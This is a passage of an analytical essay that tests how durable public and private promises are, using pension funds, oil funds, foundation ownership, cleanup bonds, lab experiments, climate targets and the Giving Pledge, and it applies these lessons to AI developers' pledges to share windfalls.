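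Illinois underfunded its public pensions for decades. A report to its legislature described them as insolvent in 1917. The delegates who drafted the state's 1970 constitution hoped its pension clause would force legislators to set aside enough money, as they believed the same wording had done in New York. The state's funds held 41.8% of what they owed just before the clause took effect and almost exactly the same share more than forty years later, although the legislature had adopted new funding plans in 1989 and 1995. Federal securities regulators found that the state's low contributions were the main reason its pension shortfall grew by $57 billion between 1996 and 2010.

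Poor investment returns can't explain most of this. The Illinois Municipal Retirement Fund, which covers local government workers, faced the same markets and constitutional clause but didn't rely on the state government for funding. At the end of 2013 it held 96.7% of what it owed. The clause protected pensions equally in both systems, so the difference must have come mainly from how reliably each system's funders paid in.

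State and local pension funding has improved nationally. Equable Institute's *State of Pensions 2026* (2026) estimated that plans now hold 85% of what they owe, the highest share since 2009, but are still $1.13 trillion short. New Jersey and Illinois remain below 60%. For fiscal year 2025, the Center for Retirement Research's *The Funded Status of Public Plans Keeps Improving* gave a lower national figure than Equable, 77.7% compared with 81.2%, but found that governments have become more likely to pay their required contributions.

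Today's taxpayers and workers are paying much of the cost of past neglect. Government employers now put 31.8 cents into pensions for every dollar of pay, up from 9.3 cents in 2001. About 22 cents of this goes towards old shortfalls and only 9 cents towards the pensions workers are earning now. New employees often get smaller pensions too. Illinois, for example, lowered benefits for anyone who joined after the start of 2011, since its constitution protects only existing members.

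Underfunding is therefore a kind of delayed breach of promise. The officeholders who make the promise get credit for it and have usually left by the time the money runs short.

### Detroit and Central Falls

In July 2013, Detroit filed the largest bankruptcy by an American city, with debts of about $18 billion. Michigan's constitution makes earned public pensions a contractual obligation that the state and its cities may not diminish or impair, so retirees argued that the city could not cut their pensions.

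In December 2013 Steven Rhodes, the federal judge in Detroit's bankruptcy, ruled against the pensioners. Michigan's constitution treated pensions as contracts, and bankruptcy lets a debtor out of contracts it can't afford. The US Constitution's Contracts Clause didn't protect the pensioners because it restricts only the states. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make bankruptcy law, and that law overrides a state constitution. Rhodes pointed out that Michigan could have given pensioners a secured claim on city property or guaranteed their pensions itself, but it had done neither.

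The final plan, which Rhodes approved in November 2014, treated different groups and benefits very differently.

| Benefit | Cut |
|---|---|
| General workers' base pensions | 4.5% |
| General workers' yearly increases | All |
| Police officers' and firefighters' base pensions | None |
| Police officers' and firefighters' yearly increases | 55% |
| Retiree health care | About 90% |

Some general workers lost more, up to about 20% of their pensions in total, because the city took back interest it said it had wrongly credited to their savings accounts.

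The cuts would have been deeper without outside money. Detroit owned the art in the Detroit Institute of Arts, and other creditors wanted the city to sell it. Instead, charitable foundations, the museum's donors and the state of Michigan pledged the equivalent of $816 million over twenty years to support the pensions, and the city transferred the art to a non-profit that would keep it in Detroit. The city had warned general retirees that they could lose up to 27% of their base pensions if they rejected the deal. Both groups of pensioners voted for the deal by large majorities.

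Even so, the 4.5% figure understates the general retirees' loss. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the next ten years, so a pension that never increased lost about a quarter of its purchasing power, on top of the original cut.

Central Falls, a Rhode Island city of about 19,000 people, went bankrupt in August 2011 and cut some retired police officers' and firefighters' pensions by as much as 55%. The city had no art collection to attract donors, but the state then added enough money to limit the loss to 25% for the first five years. The city paid its bondholders in full. Shortly before the bankruptcy, Rhode Island had passed a law giving them first claim on local tax revenue, because lawmakers worried that lenders would otherwise charge other cities more to borrow. Rhodes said Michigan could have given its pensioners this sort of secured claim.

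Comparing Detroit with Central Falls suggests that a constitutional promise gives pensioners little protection once a city is insolvent and federal law lets it break the promise. Only Detroit's pensioners had a constitutional guarantee, and they did better, but mainly because somebody else was willing to pay. States can't file for bankruptcy, so Illinois can't use it to avoid the obligations in its own constitution.

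A court can also allow cuts before a city reaches bankruptcy. In Cranston, another Rhode Island city, the police and fire pension plan held only 16.9% of what it owed in 2012, and 57 of its 480 members were active workers. A judge found that retirees had a contractual right to 3% yearly increases but let the city suspend them anyway. Cranston had considered more than 25 alternatives, and the judge concluded that it hadn't caused its own emergency. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts, there are only two reported cases where emergency powers were the sole justification for otherwise unconstitutional pension cuts, both in Rhode Island.

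### Social Security: no contract, but many voters

Social Security, the federal pension programme, has much weaker legal protection than most state pensions. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, paid Social Security taxes for 19 years before receiving $55.60 a month. In 1956 the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. It also stopped his payments, under a law that Congress had passed after he left the party. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court ruled against him five to four. It held that workers don't have a contractual or accrued property right to Social Security, and that Congress needs the flexibility to change the programme. Congress had explicitly reserved the right to do so in the original 1935 law.

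Despite this, Social Security retirees have mostly received what they expected. In December 2025 the programme paid 70 million people, according to the Social Security Board of Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026). Almost every American worker pays into it and hopes to draw from it. Older people vote in large numbers, and retirees can see at once if their monthly payment has shrunk. A politician who proposes a cut therefore angers millions of well-organised voters and wins little support.

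In May 1981, President Ronald Reagan proposed sharply cutting Social Security benefits for people who retired at 62, starting the following January. Workers who were months away from retiring would have lost money they had planned on. Within days the Senate, which Reagan's party controlled, voted 96–0 for a resolution against cutting early retirees' benefits so abruptly.

Two years later, when the retirement fund was months from running out, Congress did cut benefits, but it scheduled the largest cut far in the future. It raised the full retirement age gradually from 65 to 67. The full two-year increase applied only to people born in 1960 or later, who were then 23 or younger. If they claim at 65, they get about 13% less than they would have under the old rules. Congress also raised payroll taxes sooner than planned. Retirees lost much less than the young did. Congress taxed some of the benefits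 of better-off retirees and delayed one cost-of-living increase by six months.

Political protection seems to work well for a large group that is about to lose something it can see. It did nothing for Nestor, who was unpopular and had left the country, and little for people in their early twenties who weren't thinking about retirement. The intended beneficiaries of an AI windfall have more in common with Nestor and those young people than with the retirees. Many are foreigners who can't vote where the company is based, or people who don't yet know they have anything to lose.

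The next test is Social Security, whose reserves fell from a peak of $2.91 trillion in 2020 to $2.56 trillion by the end of 2025. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Board of Trustees* (2026) projected that the retirement fund will run out in the last quarter of 2032. Tax revenue would then cover 78% of benefits, and the rest would stop automatically because the programme can't legally spend money it doesn't have. Someone due $2,000 a month would get $1,560. If Congress let the retirement fund draw on the separate disability fund, the money would last until 2034, and 83% of benefits would still be payable. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026) put the payable share at 65% by 2100.

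Congress has always acted before such a cut took effect, and the same political pressure will probably make it act again. But it could do so by raising taxes or cutting younger workers' benefits, as it did in 1983.

### A rule for cutting, written in advance

The Netherlands tried to be more honest about workplace pensions by setting out beforehand what would happen if the money ran short. Pension funds had to hold assets worth roughly 105% of the pensions they had promised. A fund that fell below this level had to submit a recovery plan, and if it hadn't recovered by a deadline, it had to cut pensions, including those of people already retired.

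Many funds fell below the minimum after the 2008 financial crisis, and their deadlines arrived at the end of 2012. In April 2013, 68 of them cut pensions. ABP, the large fund for civil servants and teachers, cut them by 0.5%, and PMT, which covers metalworkers, cut them by 6.3%. These cuts were orderly and small compared with those in Central Falls, partly because the funds still had most of the money they needed.

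The rule had been public for years, but many people had thought their pensions were guaranteed and felt cheated. Support for 50PLUS, a new party for older voters, rose sharply in opinion polls. From 2015 the government let funds spread cuts over up to ten years. When several of the largest funds faced further cuts at the end of 2019, the minister responsible let funds with at least 90% of the required money postpone the cuts. So the government enforced the rule once, then relaxed it when millions of people were about to face cuts again.

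This suggests that a rule for emergencies needs as much protection from political pressure as the original promise does. In the Dutch case, the pressure came from beneficiaries who wanted to be paid in full. If an AI developer set out in advance the conditions for relaxing a safeguard, its own investors and managers would push in the other direction, for it to find that those conditions had been met.

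The Netherlands has since moved away from promising a fixed pension. Under a law that took effect in July 2023, funds have until 2028 to switch to pensions that rise and fall more directly with their investments. Workers bear more of the risk, as they do with a 401(k), but funds can keep a shared reserve to soften losses in bad years.

### Which protections held

Legal protection made the most difference when a government was short of money but could still raise more. In that situation, Illinois's constitutional clause protected both base pensions and yearly increases. Colorado had no such clause, and its retirees kept their base pensions but got smaller yearly increases. Once a city was insolvent, its creditors did better with a secured claim or an outside donor than with a constitutional right. Neither secured claims nor constitutional rights made legislators save enough.

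An AI developer with a windfall could afford to pay, so a clearly written and legally binding promise might do more for the public than Detroit's experience suggests. The comparison with Illinois is weaker if the developer has become powerful enough to ignore a court, because the Illinois legislature obeyed the state's judges even though it disagreed with them.

The famous cases also make government promises look less reliable than they are. Detroit and Central Falls drew attention because city bankruptcies are rare. Between 2010 and 2013, 17 states cut cost-of-living increases and 33 did not, and Equable Institute now classes 28 states as having well-funded pensions and manageable debts. Court records are biased in the same direction, because nobody sues over a cut that a legislature abandoned after its lawyers warned it would lose in court. But court records also miss some failures. When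 a government quietly skips a contribution, it usually breaks no rule that a worker could enforce, and the cost may not appear until long after the people responsible have retired.

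## Money set aside in advance: Alaska's dividend, foundation-owned firms and cleanup funds

Taking assets back is harder than withholding a payment, so promises should last longer once the promisor has handed over the assets. Alaska is an unusually clear test of this because its constitution protects the capital in its oil fund but leaves the yearly payments to ordinary politics.

### Alaska's fund and its dividend

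In 1976 Alaskans amended their state constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund. At least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and similar income must go into the fund's principal, which the state may invest but can't spend unless voters approve another constitutional amendment.

The amendment doesn't protect the money the fund earns. Since 1982 those earnings have gone into a separate reserve that the legislature can spend, and part of them pays a yearly dividend to almost every resident. The formula in state law takes 21% of the fund's net income over the past five years, halves it and divides the result among everyone eligible. If the fund earned $4 billion a year and 600,000 people qualified, each would get $3,500.

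The state set the dividend by formula for more than thirty years, and in 2015 each eligible Alaskan received $2,072. Then, with oil revenue falling, Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut the 2016 dividend money from $1.362 billion to $695.65 million. The legislature didn't override the veto, and the payment fell to $1,022.

One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the legislature to commit the fund's income to dividends permanently, with no yearly veto. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Alaska's constitution generally forbids the state from earmarking revenue, because its framers wanted elected officials to keep control of spending. The amendment exempted money going into the fund but not income coming out of it. Without another amendment, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding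 just as other state programs." As in New Jersey's pension case, the legislature had made a promise it had no power to make binding.

The formula is still in state law, but legislators now negotiate a new amount every year.

| Year | Dividend paid | Amount under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | about twice as much |
| 2017 | $1,100 | more than $2,300 |
| 2024 | $1,702 | about $3,500 |
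| 2026 | $1,200 | about $3,650 |

The payments up to 2024 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*, and the formula amount for 2017 from Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017). The dividend has also become erratic. It rose to $3,284 in 2022 and fell to $1,000 in 2025, the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). This year's $1,200 includes $200 towards energy costs, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). Sabbatini reported in *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget* that following the formula would have cost $2.4 billion, compared with $674 million for a $1,000 dividend.

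The principal has survived, and stood at $59.4 billion in June 2026 out of a total fund of $91.9 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). But the constitution doesn't protect it from inflation. State law calls for a yearly transfer from the earnings reserve to keep up with prices, and the legislature has to approve each one. Lawmakers approved no transfer in seven of the twelve years to 2026, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion and none of it went into* (2026). Even after an unusually large transfer in 2020, the principal was $4.6 billion short of what the inflation formula required over those years. That money is still in the fund, but in the earnings reserve, which legislators can spend.

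Alaska has kept to another of its statutes better than to the dividend formula. Since 2018 this law has limited the state's yearly withdrawals from the fund to 5% of the fund's average value over five earlier years. The withdrawals listed in the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Understanding the Fund* have risen steadily under this limit, from $2.7 billion to $3.8 billion a year. In 2024 a House committee considered taking about $800 million more to pay a dividend above $3,000 but voted against it, according to The Alaska Current's *In a bizarre twist, House Finance Committee backs down from full PFD* (2024).

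Legislators could ignore either statute, but they had more reason to follow the spending limit. The fund supplies over 55% of the state's unrestricted general revenue, so overspending it would shrink their future budgets. Cutting the dividend frees money for schools and other services, and helps them avoid bringing back an income tax, which Alaska has not had since 1980.

In April 2024, the Alaska House voted down a constitutional amendment to guarantee the dividend. It won 22 of the 40 votes, five fewer than it needed, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska House votes down constitutional guarantee for Permanent Fund dividend*. The amendment would have required the state to pay a dividend "according to a formula set out in law", but legislators could still have changed the formula by an ordinary vote.

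While running for governor again this year, Walker proposed ending the dividend in return for a single payment of $10,000 (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*). That is less than three years of dividends under the formula, but more than eight years at the current rate. The governor-elect, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, wants a new constitutional amendment on the fund. Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment*, argues that the amendment should protect the dividend as well as the capital.

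More than 600,000 people receive the dividend, and most of them can vote for the legislators who set it. If such a large and well-informed group couldn't preserve the dividend formula, people waiting for a share of an AI windfall shouldn't expect an unprotected payout rule to last.

### Norway's spending rule

Norway has a much bigger oil fund, worth roughly $2 trillion, and has kept to a spending rule for 25 years without putting it into law. The rule limits the government's average spending from the fund over time to the fund's expected return after inflation, so the government can spend more in a recession but should spend less in good years. The government first estimated the return at 4% a year and now uses 3%.

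*Handlingsregelen 25 år* (Skjæveland, 2026) reports that governments have proposed spending between 2.5% and 2.8% of the fund in nearly every budget of the past decade, except during the pandemic. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026* put the figure at 2.8% for 2026. Skjæveland led the group of officials who designed the spending rule, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the budget figures support him.

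He thinks the rule's simplicity helped. Politicians could tell voters that they were cutting only the new growth in the forest. Voters and politicians also remembered the crisis of the late 1980s and early 1990s, when unemployment tripled and Norway's three largest banks failed. Finance ministers from five parties followed the rule, including Kristin Halvorsen of the Socialist Left, who told her officials that she couldn't promise to love it but would obey it. Officials at first called the rule a chalk line, but dropped the name because chalk rubs out too easily.

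The rule also has some legal support. The fund can invest only abroad, so ministers can't use it to pay for favoured projects at home. The state can't borrow to cover its budget while the fund has money. Politicians have still looked for ways round the rule, for example by trying to classify replacing a lost frigate as something other than ordinary spending.

Norway's restraint has been easier than it looks. The fund has grown to almost three times the size the ministry forecast in 2001, so ministers could follow the rule and still spend more. The government has proposed spending 608.4 billion kroner in 2027, up from the 579.4 billion it proposed for 2026 (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år*, 2026). The IMF (2025) agreed that the rule had served Norway well, but warned that spending was rising and tended to rise most in good times. The best evidence that politicians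 would accept a real sacrifice is the reduction from 4% to 3%, which removed tens of billions of kroner from what they could spend each year. A finance minister from the Progress Party made that change, even though the party had long campaigned to spend more oil money.

The fund's early history also supports O'Keefe and colleagues' argument that AI firms should sign a windfall clause before anyone expects a windfall. When Norway passed the law creating the fund in 1990, officials doubted that any money would ever go into it. Skjæveland suspects that this let the drafters work without people fighting over the proceeds. They set strict principles that have lasted ever since.

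### Companies that belong to a foundation

Norway and Alaska still own their funds. A company's founder can go further and give the company to a foundation. The Danish brewer J.C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science, and later left it his brewery.

A Danish foundation of this kind has no owners. Its founder can't take the assets back, and its board has to follow the purpose in its charter. The foundation usually keeps enough votes to control the company and uses its share of the dividends to make grants. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, owns about 28% of the shares in the drug company Novo Nordisk and gets about 28% of the dividends. It holds about 77% of the votes because its special shares carry ten times as many votes as ordinary ones.

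The Danish Business Authority supervises most foundations that own companies. It can remove board members who neglect their duties, and a foundation needs official permission to change its purpose. The authority makes sure the board follows the charter but leaves business decisions to the board.

These owners seem to be patient. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared foundation-owned Danish companies with other Danish companies and found that the foundations rarely sold and that their companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Supporters of the model often quote a Danish estimate that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for forty years, compared with about 10% of others.

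Foundation ownership may not explain all of that difference. Founders usually give away companies that are already profitable, and a founder who wants to leave a legacy may have built a more durable company to begin with. Researchers can compare firms of similar size and age in the same industry, but they can't assign companies to foundations at random. Low debt might also explain much of the survival, and a family-owned firm could get the same benefit by avoiding borrowing.

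A long-lived company doesn't necessarily do much for the public, either. A foundation that refuses every offer for its company keeps it independent, even if selling it would pay for far more research. The board may come to see protecting the company as its real job, especially if the charter lists the company's welfare among the foundation's purposes.

The Carlsberg Foundation's charter once required it to own at least 51% of the brewer's capital. In 2007 the foundation lowered this minimum to 25%, while keeping its majority of the votes. Carlsberg could then issue new shares to help pay for its part in the takeover of a British rival, Scottish & Newcastle. The foundation had loosened a long-standing protection to suit the company's plans, though a bigger brewer might eventually provide more money for science.

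The Dutch foundation behind IKEA is a more worrying example. In 2006 The Economist estimated that it was the world's richest charity and found that it was also one of the least generous. The structure had protected IKEA very well from takeovers and taxes. The US Congress had similar worries in 1969, when it passed a law that generally stops a private foundation and its insiders from together holding more than 20% of a company's voting shares. This is partly why the Danish model is rare in the United States.

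A foundation with votes can force changes at a company. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk's share price had fallen by more than half from its peak, the foundation demanded sweeping changes to the company's board. The chair and six other independent directors left. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had once been the company's chief executive, then became the company's chair. That may have been good for the business, but it left the same person chairing both the company and the charity that is supposed to oversee it.

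The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, could face the same conflict. To judge whether such a foundation serves the public, outsiders would need to know how much it gives away and whether its board is free to make decisions that disappoint the company. They could learn little about either from the company's survival.

### Nuclear trusts and coal's self-bonds

Cleaning up a nuclear plant or a coal mine is expensive, and the largest bills come after the site has stopped earning money, when the company has a strong incentive to abandon it. American regulators therefore require companies in both industries to show in advance that they can pay, but they have accepted very different kinds of proof.

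Most owners of nuclear reactors pay into a trust while the plant is operating. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a minimum amount and checks the balance at least every two years. An outside trustee holds the money, which the owner can generally withdraw only for decommissioning. The trust can't invest directly in the shares of its owner or of any other nuclear operator, which is a stricter rule than the one for company pensions. By the late 2010s these trusts held more than $60 billion.

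Nuclear plants' cleanup funds lost value in the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2009 the NRC asked the owners of 18 plants how they would make up shortfalls. The NRC checked the funds regularly, so it found the shortfalls while most of the plants still had years of operation left. Markets then recovered, which made up much of the missing money.

The trusts have also survived their owners' bankruptcies. When the California utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing an estimated $30 billion in wildfire claims, it had roughly $3 billion in separate trusts for its nuclear plants, which wildfire victims and lenders couldn't take. At the Zion plant in Illinois, two reactors shut in 1998. More than a decade later, a contractor began dismantling them, paid from a trust of more than $800 million.

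But the required minimum covers only the cost of removing radioactive material from the plant, not of storing used fuel or restoring the land afterwards. A trust can therefore meet the minimum and still be too small to pay for all three.

Under a 1977 federal law, coal companies must also guarantee that cleanup will be paid for before they start mining. Most buy a surety bond, an insurer's promise to pay for the cleanup if the company doesn't. But the law also lets states accept a "self-bond" from a company that looks financially strong. A self-bond is the company's own promise to pay, and the company shows the regulator its accounts or credit rating as evidence that it can. It sets no money aside, and no outsider guarantees the cleanup.

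Three of the largest American coal companies went bankrupt within nine months: Alpha Natural Resources in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April 2016. Together they had well over $2 billion in self-bonds. Demand for coal had fallen as power stations switched to cheap natural gas, and the companies had borrowed heavily to buy rivals when prices were high.

The tests did not disqualify Alpha early enough. In May 2015 Wyoming concluded that Alpha no longer qualified for self-bonding and gave it 90 days to replace $411 million of guarantees. By then few insurers would have wanted the business, and Alpha filed for bankruptcy before replacing the guarantees. Peabody had passed the test by using the accounts of a subsidiary whose finances looked healthier than the group's.

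Wyoming could have tried to close the mines, but it didn't want to carry out that threat. Closing them would have cost thousands of jobs and perhaps caused the abandonment the state feared. Wyoming settled for a priority claim on a small part of what each company had promised.

| Company | Self-bonds in Wyoming | Priority claim | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | $411 million | $61 million | 15% |
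| Arch | $486 million | $75 million | 15% |
| Peabody | $728 million | $127 million | 17% |
| Total | $1,625 million | $263 million | 16% |

If all three companies had abandoned their mines, Wyoming would have had to compete with other creditors for the remaining $1.36 billion. Luckily for the state, coal prices recovered somewhat, and Arch and Peabody came out of bankruptcy with outside guarantees in place of their self-bonds. A new company, Contura, took over Alpha's Wyoming mines and replaced Alpha's self-bonds with outside guarantees too. In 2019 Wyoming tightened its rules so that few companies could self-bond.

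That year Blackjewel, the latest operator of Alpha's former mines in Wyoming, suddenly went bankrupt and sent its workers home. Contura still held the mining permits, and insurers had guaranteed the cleanup with surety bonds, so this time the state didn't depend on the bankrupt company's promise. But an insurer that covers many coal companies could itself fail if they all collapse together.

Nuclear utilities could set money aside more easily than coal companies could, because state regulators let many of them collect decommissioning money from customers who had nowhere else to buy electricity. A coal company that raised its prices to fill a trust might have lost customers to a rival. This competition helps explain why coal companies resisted paying in advance, but it also made them more likely to fail, so they needed outside guarantees more.

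### What an AI developer could copy

A developer that gave shares to a foundation would copy only one feature of the nuclear trusts, that the money belongs to somebody else. Anthropic's new fund doesn't have that feature yet, because the company still wholly owns it. The nuclear trusts also have a regulator that checks the balance and can demand more money. A foundation whose trustees were all chosen by the developer would have nobody in that role.

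The foundation would also need a payout rule that is as hard to change as its ownership of the shares. Otherwise it could end up like Alaska's fund, where the capital is safe but the payments depend on each year's politics. For example, a charter could require the foundation to give away at least 4% of its assets every year and let the board reduce this only with an outside regulator's consent. The charter would also have to let the foundation sell some shares, which it might need to do in years without dividends.

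The developer's own shares suit a promise to share a windfall quite well, because they will be worth most if the windfall arrives. If the company fails, the shares will be worthless, but there will be no windfall to share. The shares would be a poor way to back a promise to compensate people harmed by the company's AI, because a serious accident could destroy the share price just when the victims needed the money. Regulators made this mistake with coal. For that promise, a developer would do better to follow the nuclear rule and fill the trust with assets whose value doesn't depend on its success.

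## Experiments and large samples: how often are promises kept?

A nuclear trust can pay for a cleanup even if the plant's owner doesn't want to. Most AI developers' promises have no such backing, so their value depends on how often people and companies keep promises that nobody can enforce. Economists have studied this in the laboratory, where they can randomly choose who gets the chance to make a promise.

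### Promises between strangers

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) paired students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, for a game with real money. Player A first decides whether to trust player B. If A doesn't, each gets $5. If A does, B can take $14 and leave A with nothing, or accept $10 and roll a die that pays A $12 unless it lands on one. If A ends up with nothing, A can't tell whether B took the $14 or the die landed on one, and the two never play together again.

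A purely selfish B would never roll, whatever B had written to A. But 44% of Bs rolled when they couldn't send a message, and 67% did when they could write A a note first. The notes also made A more willing to trust, and the share of pairs in which A went in and B rolled rose from 20% to 50%. When A had less to gain from trusting, fewer Bs rolled, but notes still raised the share who did from 25% to 49%. Letting A write to B made no significant difference, so contact alone wasn't enough to produce the effect.

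Across both versions of the game, 79% of the Bs who promised to roll, or wrote that they intended to, rolled, compared with 33% of the other Bs who could have sent a note.

*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a double-blind repeat of the experiment that gave statistically indistinguishable results, so the players weren't just trying to impress the experimenters. The wording of a promise may matter more. In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg let players send only a ready-made promise or nothing at all, and they behaved much as they had without messages. A company's formal pledge to the public may be closer to the ready-made promise than to a handwritten note.

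### Why people kept their word

Charness and Dufwenberg thought people kept their promises to avoid the guilt of disappointing someone. Bs who believed A expected them to roll were indeed more likely to do so. But a B who already planned to roll might have assumed that A could guess the plan.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the effect of a promise from the effect of the expectation it creates. He had 192 students in Jena, Germany, exchange short messages in pairs, and most promised to roll. A computer then chose one member of each pair to decide, and gave half of these deciders a new partner. The deciders knew about the switch and could read any promise the new partner had received from somebody else. The new partners didn't know, so they had the same reason to expect a roll as before.

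Deciders kept their own promises to roll 73% of the time. When they had made a promise but were moved to a partner who had received one from somebody else, 54% rolled, even though they believed this partner's expectations were about as high. That was almost the same as the 52% who rolled when the new partner had received no promise. Expectations may still have some influence, because within each group, deciders who thought their partner expected a roll were more likely to roll. But people seem to keep a promise largely because they made it themselves.

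This is discouraging for long-term promises by companies. A chief executive appointed in 2040 would be in much the same position as a decider who read somebody else's promise. The comparison isn't exact, because a new chief executive takes over an office and may feel bound by the company's earlier promises, whereas Vanberg's deciders had no connection with the person who made the promise. The problem is smaller for personal pledges like those of Anthropic's founders, at least while the founders are alive.

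The stakes were also small. A player gained only $4 in California or €4 in Jena by breaking a promise, yet between a fifth and just over a quarter of promisers did so. They had made the promise minutes earlier, and each decided alone. A company director deciding whether to give away billions would have years to find reasons against it, colleagues who might agree with those reasons, and a duty to shareholders.

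### Corporate climate targets

Companies' targets for cutting carbon emissions are more like AI developers' promises because they are public and voluntary, and fall due years later, often under different managers. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. Each target had run for more than three years and covered over 80% of either the company's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought.

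| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 30.7% |

*How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) reports that Finnair, Finland's national airline, had stopped mentioning its 2020 target in its financial statements by 2020 and had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead.

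Some companies that dropped a target had replaced it with a tougher one. But Jiang and colleagues could often use a company's published emissions to check whether it would have met the dropped target, and 63% of the targets they could check would have been missed. If the same rate held for all 320 companies that dropped targets, about 28% of the whole sample fell short, over three times the share that reported doing so. The pandemic can't explain most of the dropped targets, because only 15% were dropped in 2020.

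Even these figures may overstate how well companies met their targets. The companies reported their own progress to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data, and the sample leaves out any that stopped reporting to CDP altogether. A company that met one target and quietly dropped another counts as having met its target.

Companies faced little public scrutiny or penalty for missing their targets. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the miss. The media covered three of the 88, and none of the 320 cases in which a target disappeared. Missed targets were not followed by significant changes in share prices, the tone of media coverage or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Environmental ratings generally didn't fall either, although one agency lowered its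 ratings of companies that had missed easy targets. Announcing a target, by contrast, had improved a company's ratings and media coverage.

The three companies in the news were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear, and all three had admitted the failure in their own reports. In the days around the article about each company, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by 5.8% relative to what the market would predict, and FedEx's fell by 4.2%. Shareholders submitted environmental proposals to both companies the next year. Two share price movements could easily be coincidence, but if the penalty is real, it falls only on companies that admit they failed.

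*Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) found that the number of company net zero targets was still growing despite political opposition, and that rollbacks were the exception. This is mildly reassuring, but most of these targets aren't due for decades, and the 2020 record suggests that many companies drop a target without announcing it.

### The Giving Pledge

In 2010 Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge, which asks billionaires to promise at least half their wealth to charity, either during their lives or in their wills. It has no legal force, and its administrators don't track who has given what. 256 individuals, couples and families had signed by 2025.

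In *The Giving Pledge at 15*, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how many signatories had kept their word. They wrote the review for the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank that wants higher taxes on large fortunes. They counted a pledge as fulfilled if the signatory's total giving was at least 50% of the sum of that giving and the person's current wealth, or wealth at death.

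Of the 57 American signatories from 2010, 32 were still alive and still billionaires. They had given away an average of 17.8% of their wealth. Only one couple, Laura and John Arnold, had given away more than half (62%), with $4.76 billion given and $2.93 billion left. The combined wealth of the 32 had grown by 283% since they signed, so most were getting richer much faster than they were giving money away.

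The result for living signatories looks worse than it is. The pledge lets them wait until they die, so the other 31 haven't broken it. The formula also counts old gifts at their original value while the donor's remaining wealth keeps growing. If a signatory with $2 billion gave away half on the day she signed, and the other half then grew by 283% to $3.83 billion, her giving would count as only 21% under the formula. The count of living signatories who fulfilled the pledge also leaves out 11 original signatories who had dropped below a billion dollars, seven of them at least partly because they had given so much.

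Signatories who have died are a better test, because they can no longer postpone giving. Collins and colleagues found that eight of the 22 American signatories who had died gave away at least half their wealth, including Chuck Feeney, who gave away his entire $8 billion fortune before he died. They counted 13 who gave less, which leaves one unaccounted for, and some estates were still unsettled. By this count, slightly more than a third kept the promise. The true share could be quite different, because the sample is only 22 people and records of private giving are incomplete.

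Whether the pledge was kept also depends on what counts as giving. The 2010 signatories had donated about $206 billion, 80% of it to private foundations, mostly controlled by the donors or their families. Money in a foundation is legally committed to charity, but it may take decades to reach anyone. In 2023 the foundations of the living 2010 signatories held $120 billion and paid out a median of 9.2% of their assets, well above the legal minimum of 5%.

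The Giving Pledge replied that the review relied on incomplete data and excluded gifts to foundations (Lutz, 2025, *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett's Giving Pledge*). The first complaint is fair, and Collins and colleagues admit that their record is incomplete. The second is wrong, because their formula counts gifts to foundations in full. In March 2026 the Pledge's interim leader, Taryn Jensen, said that many signatories had already met their commitments (Angelo, 2026, *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon the Giving Pledge*), but the Pledge doesn't track its members' giving, so it would struggle to prove this. Chuck Collins was milder in an interview (Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025, *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?*). He didn't want the Pledge to shut down, and he blamed the economy rather than the billionaires for how fast their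 fortunes had grown.

Buffett's case shows why judging early is risky. In *My Philanthropic Pledge*, Buffett (2010) promised to give away more than 99% of his wealth. By the formula, he had given about a quarter when the review came out. He has since died, and his three children are due to distribute his remaining shares, worth about $156.6 billion, to four foundations, according to IBTimes UK's *'Not Guilt, but Rather Gratitude'* (2026). If they do, he will have kept his pledge by a wide margin.

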